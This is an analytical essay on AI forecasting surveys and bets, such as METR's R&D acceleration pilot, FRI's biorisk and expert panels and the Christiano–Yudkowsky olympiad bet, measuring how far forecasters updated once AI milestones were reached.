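METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) presents a pilot survey designed with FRI. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, whom METR calls experts. They estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple at some point before 2029.

METR measured progress in effective compute, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question resolves yes if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. This is a high bar because yearly growth factors multiply. If effective compute had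 grown tenfold a year (an invented round figure), it would have grown a millionfold in six years, so a yes would require thousandfold growth in each of two years.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast it again, supposing that AI had reached various research abilities by 2027.

| Supposed condition | Experts (start at 20%) | Superforecasters (start at 8%) | Implied change (log-odds) |
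|---|---|---|---|
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% | 0.03 for experts, 0.93 for superforecasters |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | over 50% | some much more sceptical | over 1.39 for experts |
| AI scores 1.4 on RE-Bench, a test made of day-long research tasks | little change | little change | near 0 |

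If AI outdoes people on month-long projects, the gap between the medians should shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. The best crux of the 2023 project would have narrowed the gap between its middle pair by about one point. METR's crux probably narrows the gap more because a forecaster needs few further assumptions to get from AI that does research well to faster research.

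The two groups still disagreed widely about what faster research would lead to. Participants also forecast four extreme events, including COVID-scale disasters and a doubling of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. When asked to suppose that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the disagreement did not narrow. If a threefold speedup doubled everyone's odds, for example, 0.5% would become 1% and 18% would become 30.5%.

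The groups may have imagined different scenarios. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it meant that.

Nobody appears to have asked the 18 participants again. The superforecasters' implied change of 0.93 is large, but with the noise assumed earlier, a study would need about 18 superforecasters to distinguish an update ratio of 1 from 0.5, and the pilot had ten. METR also warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

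The experts' implied change of 0.03 on the month-long projects is harder to interpret. They may have thought such projects irrelevant to the pace of progress, or they may have been almost sure that AI would manage them by 2027, so that assuming it would barely change their forecasts. METR's summary does not include the probability the experts gave the condition, which would distinguish the two explanations.

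### Which of the pilot's conditions AI has met

AI agents were improving quickly on RE-Bench before the pilot came out. *RE-Bench*, the paper that introduced the test, found that human experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent when both had 32 hours. By May 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the median human expert with the same time limit, on the five of seven tasks with available scores. The pilot set a harder condition, a score of 1.4, which one participant described as roughly the average of the best human scores.

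The median forecast from 13 people on Metaculus (2025) was that AI would reach the slightly higher score of 1.5 at the end of March 2027. AI has very probably passed 1.4 by now, although no published score appears to confirm it. LessWrong user wunan pointed out that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation when it released Claude Opus 4.5, and several stronger models have followed.

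A score of 1.4 should change few forecasts, because participants had given two kinds of reason to discount it in advance. Some already expected it. Someone at 20% who thinks the score 90% likely, and who would go to 21% if AI achieved it, must go to 11% if AI falls short, so only a failure would change this person's forecast much. Others thought the test measured the wrong thing, because developers could train models for its small number of fixed tasks or because it missed the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs. They would stay at 20% whatever the score. Once AI passes the test, both kinds of forecaster barely change their forecasts, as they said they would, so their new forecasts don't show which reason they had.

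It remains unclear whether METR's condition about month-long projects has been met. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software engineering jobs, but METR's condition is about open-ended research, whose results can't be checked simply by running them. No evaluation appears to have shown AI outperforming human researchers on such projects. The same post predicts that AI progress in 2026, measured in something like effective compute, will be "a decent amount faster" than in 2025, which is a much weaker claim than a tripling.

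There is no sign of the expert agreement that would take the median expert above 50%. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. It says new data on automated research may not settle the question, because people who disagree start from different assumptions about how the research works. If so, the crux that would move the experts most is also among the least likely to resolve.

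### Supposing that AI matched expert virologists

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the other survey. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The respondents then estimated this chance again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

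The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team:

implied change = ln(0.015/0.985) − ln(0.003/0.997) = −4.185 + 5.806 = 1.62

That is bigger than the change implied for Ruth or Tom. With the noise assumed earlier, six people would be enough to distinguish an update ratio of 1 from 0.5, and 68 took part. Superforecasters gave answers similar to the other group's, unlike in METR's pilot, so a follow-up could also compare two groups that started close together.

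The scenario placed the test result in the first three months of 2026. An expert who gave these two numbers cannot have thought such a result more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. This fits the respondents' timelines. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, and most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

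The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025. FRI worked on this finding with SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI systems for biological risks. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions. A year later, SecureBio found that pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests.

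TIME reported the survey in July 2025 under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had only said what they would forecast if AI had an ability that most of them thought was years away. By applying that forecast to current AI, TIME assumed that their update ratio would be 1. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their view of the risk had risen as they said it would, and that this would take months. As of December 2026, FRI does not appear to have published the result.

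### Another panel's forecasts after the test

FRI has published another panel's forecasts on nearly the same question. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They ran the survey after August 2025, at least four months after o3 had matched the top team. The panel forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

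The median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel had given before anyone reported o3's result. If those conditional forecasts had predicted expert opinion well, the new median should have been near 1.5%. A quarter of the panel gave 0.005% or less, and only a quarter gave more than 1%. The wider definition should, if anything, have raised the median.

Taken at face value, the update ratio is about 0, but it compares two panels, so it is indirect evidence about whether any individual changed their mind. The new panel may also have included more people who already thought the risk was low.

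New safeguards could justify part of the shortfall. The earlier panel's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Companies had begun to add such protections by mid-2025, and TIME had reported Anthropic's decision to switch on extra safeguards for a new Claude model. But TIME also noted in July that no law required DNA suppliers to screen orders, so only one of the two safeguards was in place.

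Active Site, a non-profit organisation, was running a trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work, and the new panel forecast the outcome. Its median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete three core tasks, compared with 27% of those who also had AI. The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, so it cannot have kept the earlier panel's risk estimate of 0.3% because it thought AI was useless outside written tests.

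### The same people, before and after a trial

In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group finished the tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the panel's 77 forecasters learned these results and answered FRI's survey again.

Among them, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If the 35 who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to raise or lower them, the chance of 26 or more lowering them would have been less than 1%. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

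This is closer to the missing study than anything in the 2023 project. Active Site wanted forecasters to say in advance how different results would change their view of the risk. However, Parry and colleagues do not report each person's earlier conditional forecast beside the new one, so the update ratio has to be calculated from group medians.

The panel's answers about a possible repeat of the trial in 2026 give a rough implied change. The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3% if about 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The panel had expected 27% in 2025 and learned that the figure was 5%. If a surprise in the 2025 trial counts for as much as one in a repeat, this is roughly the step from 0.7% down to 0.3%:

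implied change = ln(0.003/0.997) − ln(0.007/0.993) = −0.85

actual change = ln(0.002/0.998) − ln(0.003/0.997) = −0.41

update ratio = 0.41 / 0.85 = 0.48

The ratio could easily be very different. If the medians of 0.3% and 0.2% are rounded to one decimal place, the true fall could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and the ratio anywhere from 0 to 1. The post also gives two different starting medians for the full panel of 77 forecasters, 0.3% in the main text and 0.2% in a footnote, a difference as large as the whole change.

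The panel's starting forecast is also strange. Its members expected a 27% success rate and would forecast 0.7% at a success rate of 25%, so they should have been at about 0.7% before they saw the results, but they were at 0.3%. If they already held those conditional views in the first survey, their overall forecast didn't take account of them. The earlier panel's median looks similar, with a low baseline and a much higher conditional forecast for a situation that already existed. Perhaps forecasters get the baseline from the historical record and the conditional forecast from imagining the scenario, and never reconcile the two.

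The trial's results may not have caused the whole fall either. The second survey also showed people each other's forecasts, and the spread of opinion narrowed considerably. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately had the least reason to be surprised, yet their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger fall (0.59 in log-odds) than the whole panel's. With so few people, that difference could be chance, or it could mean that something other than surprise lowered forecasts. The survey had no comparison group that never saw the results.

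### When the condition is already true

The virology test was a crux on which the forecasters' knowledge of current AI abilities was out of date. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first AI models to outperform human virologists on the test to February 2024, ten months before FRI's survey opened. Outperforming individual virologists was easier than matching the top team. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, but the public could not use the model until April 2025.

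AI Digest was collecting forecasts of AI progress when OpenAI made that announcement, and the forecasts submitted afterwards were generally more optimistic about AI abilities, including RE-Bench scores. The experts in the epidemic survey may have had less reason to follow such news, since most had trained in biology or medicine.

If a condition is already true, the baseline forecast rests on a mistake. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% in a world where AI could match the top team, and AI already could, or was about to. The 0.3% baseline was therefore a forecast for a different world. An expert who did not know this should move fully from the baseline to the conditional forecast on hearing the news, provided nothing else has changed. A researcher measuring this change has to count from the day each forecaster heard, which may be months after the test result, and some may still not have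 heard when the researcher contacts them.

An expert who already knew the condition had been met should give the same probability with and without it, such as 0.3% for both or 1.5% for both. The group medians combine these experts with those who did not know, so the implied change of 1.62 applies only to experts who thought the condition unlikely.

Forecasters may also have pictured a more capable AI meeting the condition. Someone who expects AI to match virologists in the 2030s will tend to imagine the AI of the 2030s, which can do many other things as well. When a 2025 model passes, she learns either that AI is better than she thought or that the test was easier than she thought, and only the first should worry her much. METR (2026) describes the same uncertainty. The o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, but it remained unclear how much this would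 help a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

Nadia, an invented biosecurity expert, gives the median answers. If AI passes the test, she thinks there is a 75% chance that it can also help novices in practice, which would make the yearly risk 1.9%, and a 25% chance that it is good only at written questions, which would leave the risk at 0.3%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1.5%. She then learns that a model has passed, and later that Active Site's trial found no benefit. If the trial's result was four times as likely when AI is good only at written questions, her probability that AI helps in practice falls from 75% to 43%, and her estimate of the risk falls to about 1%.

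Nadia's update ratio is then 0.74, and she has done nothing wrong, because the trial is new evidence. She could not excuse the same shortfall by saying only that the test was easier than she had imagined, because her 25% was meant to cover that possibility. A forecaster who left it out had made a poor conditional forecast. The trial also doesn't explain why Parry and colleagues' panel was at 0.3% in its first survey, before anybody on it knew the result.

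Surveys about abilities that AI may already have could avoid much of this trouble. Researchers can ask how likely it is that an existing model already meets the condition, as well as when one will. They can also ask what else forecasters imagine will be true when a model meets it. The best approach is to run the test while the survey is open, record the forecasts, then reveal the score and ask again within days, before other news arrives. FRI and SecureBio had nearly everything they needed for this in April 2025: a result, conditional forecasts from 68 people, and an implied change large enough to detect.

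## Expert panels asked again after AI moved faster than they forecast

Unlike the epidemic survey, FRI's two largest panels mostly did not link measurable AI abilities to long-run forecasts. Their members forecast AI's near-term progress and its long-run effects, but rarely said how the answer to one question would change their answer to another, so researchers can't calculate an implied change. But AI has advanced faster than many of the near-term forecasts, so researchers can still make a weaker check, which is whether long-run views then moved in the direction of the surprise.

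The direction in which a surprise should move forecasts is clear only for some long-run questions. Forecasters who see AI improve faster than they expected should normally move their AGI date earlier and expect larger effects on society by 2040. The direction is less clear for catastrophe risk, because the 2023 participants disagreed about whether very fast AI-driven growth would be a good or bad sign. A panel may therefore have taken a surprise into account even if its risk forecasts did not change.

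### The 2022 tournament and its scores

The 2023 project took its sceptics from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists discussed threats including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The tournament had several stages so that people could update, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports minimal convergence between them.

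By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that experts and superforecasters had each assigned to what AI then achieved. Three of the questions concerned standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

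| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. By Bayes's rule, the ratios measure how strongly the results favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Someone who thought in 2022 that the two pictures were equally likely to be right should now put 72% on the experts' picture if the four results count as one surprise with a ratio of 2.5. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to 65 and the figure would be over 98%. The right figure is probably closer to 72%, since rapid improvement in language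 models caused all four results.

This doesn't carry straight over to the experts' 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Climate specialists in the same tournament also expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but progress fell short of both groups' forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. A superforecaster could reasonably conclude that specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study and that the optimists happened to be right about AI, but would still have a reason to expect faster AI progress.

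Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. FRI also found that the correlations between individual accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. Accurate forecasters did not cluster around one view of the risk. If they had, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards it.

This null result is weaker than it looks. With at most 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have reached significance. The accuracy scores also include questions on subjects as far from AI as bioweapons and hydrogen prices. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would anticipate a sudden change.

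FRI does not appear to have asked the 169 participants for their long-run forecasts again since the milestones resolved. It will have an occasion to do so in 2030, because the sceptics' top crux in the 2023 project depends on a survey of the tournament's superforecasters that year. Other tournament questions also resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

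### The same question nine months later

The tournament therefore measures well how far outcomes differed from forecasts, but it didn't ask participants again about their long-run views. FRI's other panel can track changes in long-run views, but it measures surprises less well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, beginning in June 2025. The panel started with 339 of these experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

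Asking the same people each time avoids a problem with older surveys, in which the median can shift because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a median AGI date of 2061 in a survey of AI researchers published in 2018, and 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether the researchers had updated on real progress or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit fits the 2047 date but not the 2061 date, which was more than 40 years away. Neither survey followed a fixed panel, so some of the 14-year shift may come from differences in who answered.

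In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how AI's impact on society by 2040 will rank on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels, which gives each panelist an expected level. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times.

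| Expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the surprise. A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to shifting 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "as important as electricity" to the level above it.

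The experts changed their forecasts mainly by giving modest outcomes a lower probability. Across everyone who answered each time, the average expert's probability that AI would fall short of level 8 dropped from 37% to 30%, while the probability of level 9 or 10 rose only from 32% to 35%. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8.

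The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, although months of argument in the 2022 tournament had hardly brought its two groups closer. Events may not have caused this narrowing, because FRI publishes the panel's results and superforecasters may have moved towards the experts' published numbers. Given the spread of individual answers, the difference between the two groups' rises could also be chance.

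### Whether the rise is small

Without conditional forecasts, the only standard available is a rough one from the averaging rule. Over the whole period to 2040, the squares of a rational forecaster's movements should add up, on average, to the variance she started with. The experts' average distribution has a variance of about 1.3, or a standard deviation of 1.1 levels. If news arrived evenly over the 15 years, nine months would bring about 5% of it:

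typical movement = √(0.05 × 1.3) ≈ 0.25 levels

The experts' 0.20 is therefore close to what we would expect over nine ordinary months. That benchmark is a little too high, because the average distribution includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. If only half the variance comes from a typical expert's own uncertainty, the benchmark falls to 0.18.

So the rise looks too small only if those nine months were much more surprising than usual, which is hard to show. Results on the tournament's three language-model tests had already surprised forecasters before the panel first answered, and the olympiad result came during the first survey. The panel's starting forecasts must therefore have reflected much of what the 2022 forecasters got wrong. Many of the panel's early questions are about 2030 and 2040, so they do not yet show how surprised its members have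 been since.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages. In the matched group, 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels, more than three times what ordinary news would justify. Some panelists will have read the same events differently, but the 11% who lowered AI's expected importance by more than a level during these months suggest a lot of noise. Individual forecasts in the tournament were also noisy, and taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

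With a spread of 0.9, the standard error for about 200 experts is 0.06, so their average rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance. For the superforecasters, who numbered at most 60, the standard error is at least 0.12. Their average rise of 0.39 is probably real too, but it does not differ reliably from the experts' rise, so it would be premature to conclude that the superforecasters, who had more to learn, learned more.

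### AGI dates and a forecast that AI nearly met in May

The spring 2026 survey also asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

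The 2050 date leaves out the 20% of futures in which the panel never agrees. Multiplying the medians gives approximately a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and by the same arithmetic AGI becomes as likely as not in the late 2050s. The panel had not faced the question in this form before, so the dates cannot show whether anybody's timeline had shortened, but later forecasts can be compared with them.

The survey asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours on the day the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, AI had covered nearly 90% of the growth, counted in doublings, that the median expert expected over more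 than eight months.

The panel's longer forecast is hard to reconcile with its shorter one. If the time horizon grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, it would be doubling about every seven months, and at that pace it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert put the eight-hour milestone at 2030 and the median superforecaster at 2028. Panelists may have expected progress to slow, or doubted that METR could keep measuring such long tasks. They may also have answered the two questions separately, as the biosecurity panels seem to have done with their baselines and conditional forecasts. Experts who respond to May's result by revising only their end-of-2026 forecast, and not their date for the eight-hour milestone, would also be treating the two questions separately.

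Most panelists presumably answered before 8 May and some may have answered after it, so FRI could compare the two groups' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. But probably few people answered in the last three days, and those who leave a survey until the deadline may differ in other ways. Asking everyone again would give a more useful comparison.

### How wording can imitate a change of mind

One first-wave question shows how easily a comparison between waves could go wrong. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. In November 2025, readers pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario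 in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. FRI corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The two questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

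0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If a forecaster misreads the question in one wave and reads it correctly in the next, her answer can rise from 23% to 36% without any change in her view of AI. That rise is 0.64 in log-odds, the same as the average update that McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees said their cruxes would cause. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread the question in this way.

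The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. FRI scores this question by squared error, which rewards giving the average, here 36%. Absolute error would reward giving the median, here 20%, so the same opinion can lead to three defensible answers.

FRI asked panelists to forecast a 2030 panel vote on whether progress was rapid because the vote makes those forecasts scorable, whereas nobody can score an opinion about progress. FRI also trusts the panel as a whole more than any single member. The simplest remedy is to keep that question and also ask for each panelist's own probability of rapid progress, which shows what she believes.

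The AGI question has the same structure, because it asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A panelist could forecast an earlier date because AI has improved or because colleagues have become easier to convince. The main text of FRI's summary of the survey also refers to a 90th-percentile professional when describing the milestone, while a footnote refers to top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Systems that meet these two descriptions might arrive years apart, so a future wave has to repeat the survey's own wording.

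The impact question is safer because FRI asked panelists directly for probabilities and repeated the question. But in 2025 FRI's published summaries illustrated level 9 with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, and in 2026 they used agriculture. If the examples shown to panelists changed too, that could explain some of the movement between levels.

### Later waves, and what nobody has calculated

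The two waves after the spring survey added long-run forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could usefully ask for again. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, including those that AI causes directly. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

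The newer panel's 2% is well below the tournament experts' 12%, although AI outran expectations in the four years between the surveys. Most of the difference could come from the shorter forecast period rather than a change of mind. If the 12% were spread at a constant yearly rate from 2022 to 2100, about four of the 12 percentage points would cover 2026 to 2050. The remaining gap is between different groups of people, since the newer panel includes many economists and policy specialists.

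The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and appears to be the latest with published results, comes closest to asking experts for their cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts conditional on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. For deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, the figures are 1.65 million and 500,000. Forecasts of global life satisfaction barely differ between the scenarios, so learning how fast AI progressed should barely change the experts' forecasts on that question.

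These are conditional forecasts of numbers rather than probabilities, but the check works the same way. Suppose a panelist expects a life expectancy of 88 now and 95 if progress is rapid. If progress turns out to be rapid and she raises her forecast to 91, she has moved three of the seven years she implied, a ratio of 0.43. The researcher would need to know how likely she thought rapid progress was, and can't get that from her answer to the first-wave question about the panel's vote.

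The condition will not resolve for four years, and FRI has planned the monthly surveys only through 2028. FRI will have to survey the panelists again at the end of 2030 anyway to learn which scenario they think occurred, and it could ask for their long-run forecasts then.

No published analysis appears to link individual panelists' surprise to their own changes of view, although FRI holds the answers such an analysis would need. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026 is a good test. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The experts at 30% or less had thought such a result much less likely, so if surprises drive long-run views, they should raise their forecasts of AI's impact more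 than the experts at 81% or above.

FRI would have to compare people who started with similar impact forecasts. Those who doubted AI's mathematical ability in 2025 probably also forecast low impact, and noisy low forecasts tend to rise when people are asked again, whatever has happened in between. Even so, the record of Tetlock's specialists is a reason to expect the forecasts to change little.

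## Individual forecasters who published their tests in advance

Panel members answer questions that somebody else chose, and FRI publishes mostly their medians. A few AI forecasters choose their own claims, publish them under their own names with dates and numbers, and revisit them in public. Two of these records are long enough to check. One is a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about a mathematics contest, and the other is a series of dates that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published.

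### The olympiad bet

Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, expected AI to improve quickly but fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects progress to be abrupt and hard to foresee. In November 2021 they looked for an event to which they would give different odds, and settled on an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

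Christiano began at 4%. He then went through ten past contests, found that contestants had won gold with only four of the six problems more often than he remembered, and raised his probability to 8%. A reader mentioned that Metaculus was also at about 8%, and Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano set out both numbers in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%.

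The value of the bet follows from the ratio of the two forecasts. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a view:

yes: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

no: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should put two-thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky's view if the question resolves yes, and about 52% in Christiano's if it resolves no. A no shifts trust only slightly because both men expected it.

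Even one bit may be too large an update. A reader replied that neither man had put much effort into the question, and that a win for Yudkowsky should multiply the weight given to his views by about 1.05, which is 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while people wanted to know whose model of the world was right. He would have preferred more bets, but the two could not find other clear disagreements that would resolve in time.

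In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had earned a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on the bet, was at 45% just before the contest. It resolved yes after Christiano confirmed the result.

The result should have surprised the winner, Yudkowsky, as well, since he had thought it only 16% likely. One commenter had posted a forecast of 30% in 2022 and, when asked why, offered little more than intuition. That commenter scored 1.9 bits better than Christiano and 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky.

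### What Christiano said he would change

The bet was between two views of AI and included no dates, but Christiano added conditional forecasts to it. This is one of the few cases where a named person said in advance how much a crux might change their forecasts and the crux then resolved yes. He wrote that if an AI won gold, the probability he gave to transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25% to about 40%, and the probability he gave to a hard takeoff, an abrupt jump to AI far beyond human ability, might go from 30% to 50%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

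implied change, AI by 2040 = ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.25/0.75) = 0.69

implied change, hard takeoff = ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 0.85

By the law of total probability, his 8% also committed him to falling to 23.7% and 28.3% if no AI won.

He said in advance which results would count for less. A gold without the hardest problem would cause a smaller update in the same direction, and that is what happened, because neither system solved problem 6. A silver or bronze would cause no update at all. That second rule is hard to defend. When Google DeepMind announced a silver-standard result in July 2024, a gold the next year became much more likely, and his forecast should have risen with it. At the market's 45% it should already have been

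0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7% = 31%

Christiano does not appear to have published a new 2040 forecast in the weeks after the olympiad, so his update ratio for it cannot be calculated. His other forecasts show why a later number cannot be used instead. In October 2023, nearly two years before the gold, he gave a 40% chance by 2040 of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. That is at least as demanding as transformative AI, so he had already made the full update he promised before the crux resolved. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

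If superintelligence counts as transformative AI, his chance for 2040 is almost certainly at least one-third on the same assumption. The ratio from 2022 is then at least 0.59, and probably several times larger, since the years from 2028 to 2040 must add substantially to his chance. Very little of this can be attributed to the olympiad. Christiano told Patel that his main near-term worry was the automation of AI research.

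AI also won gold in a way he had thought unlikely. Before the 2025 contest, he explained on the market's page that in 2021 he had mainly feared a traditional theorem-proving program getting lucky in a year with an easy exam, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. Both winning systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, although the one problem they missed was in combinatorics.

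This affects his two conditional forecasts differently. He had expected a gold to show that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on steadily scaling up machine learning, and this was his reason for raising the chance of a hard takeoff. If large general-purpose models won because developers had scaled them up, the result is good evidence that powerful AI is near but weaker evidence for a hard takeoff. He could reasonably have made the full update he promised on powerful AI being near and only part of the one he promised on a hard takeoff.

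In the same comment he gave reasons why his number had been low. He had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, Yudkowsky had naturally picked the claim he disagreed with most, and wanting to look consistent had held the final figure down. But he thought AI progress mattered more, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Someone who blames a miss on personal errors has less reason to change their view of AI, so it matters that he gave most of the weight to AI progress and that he wrote this before he lost.

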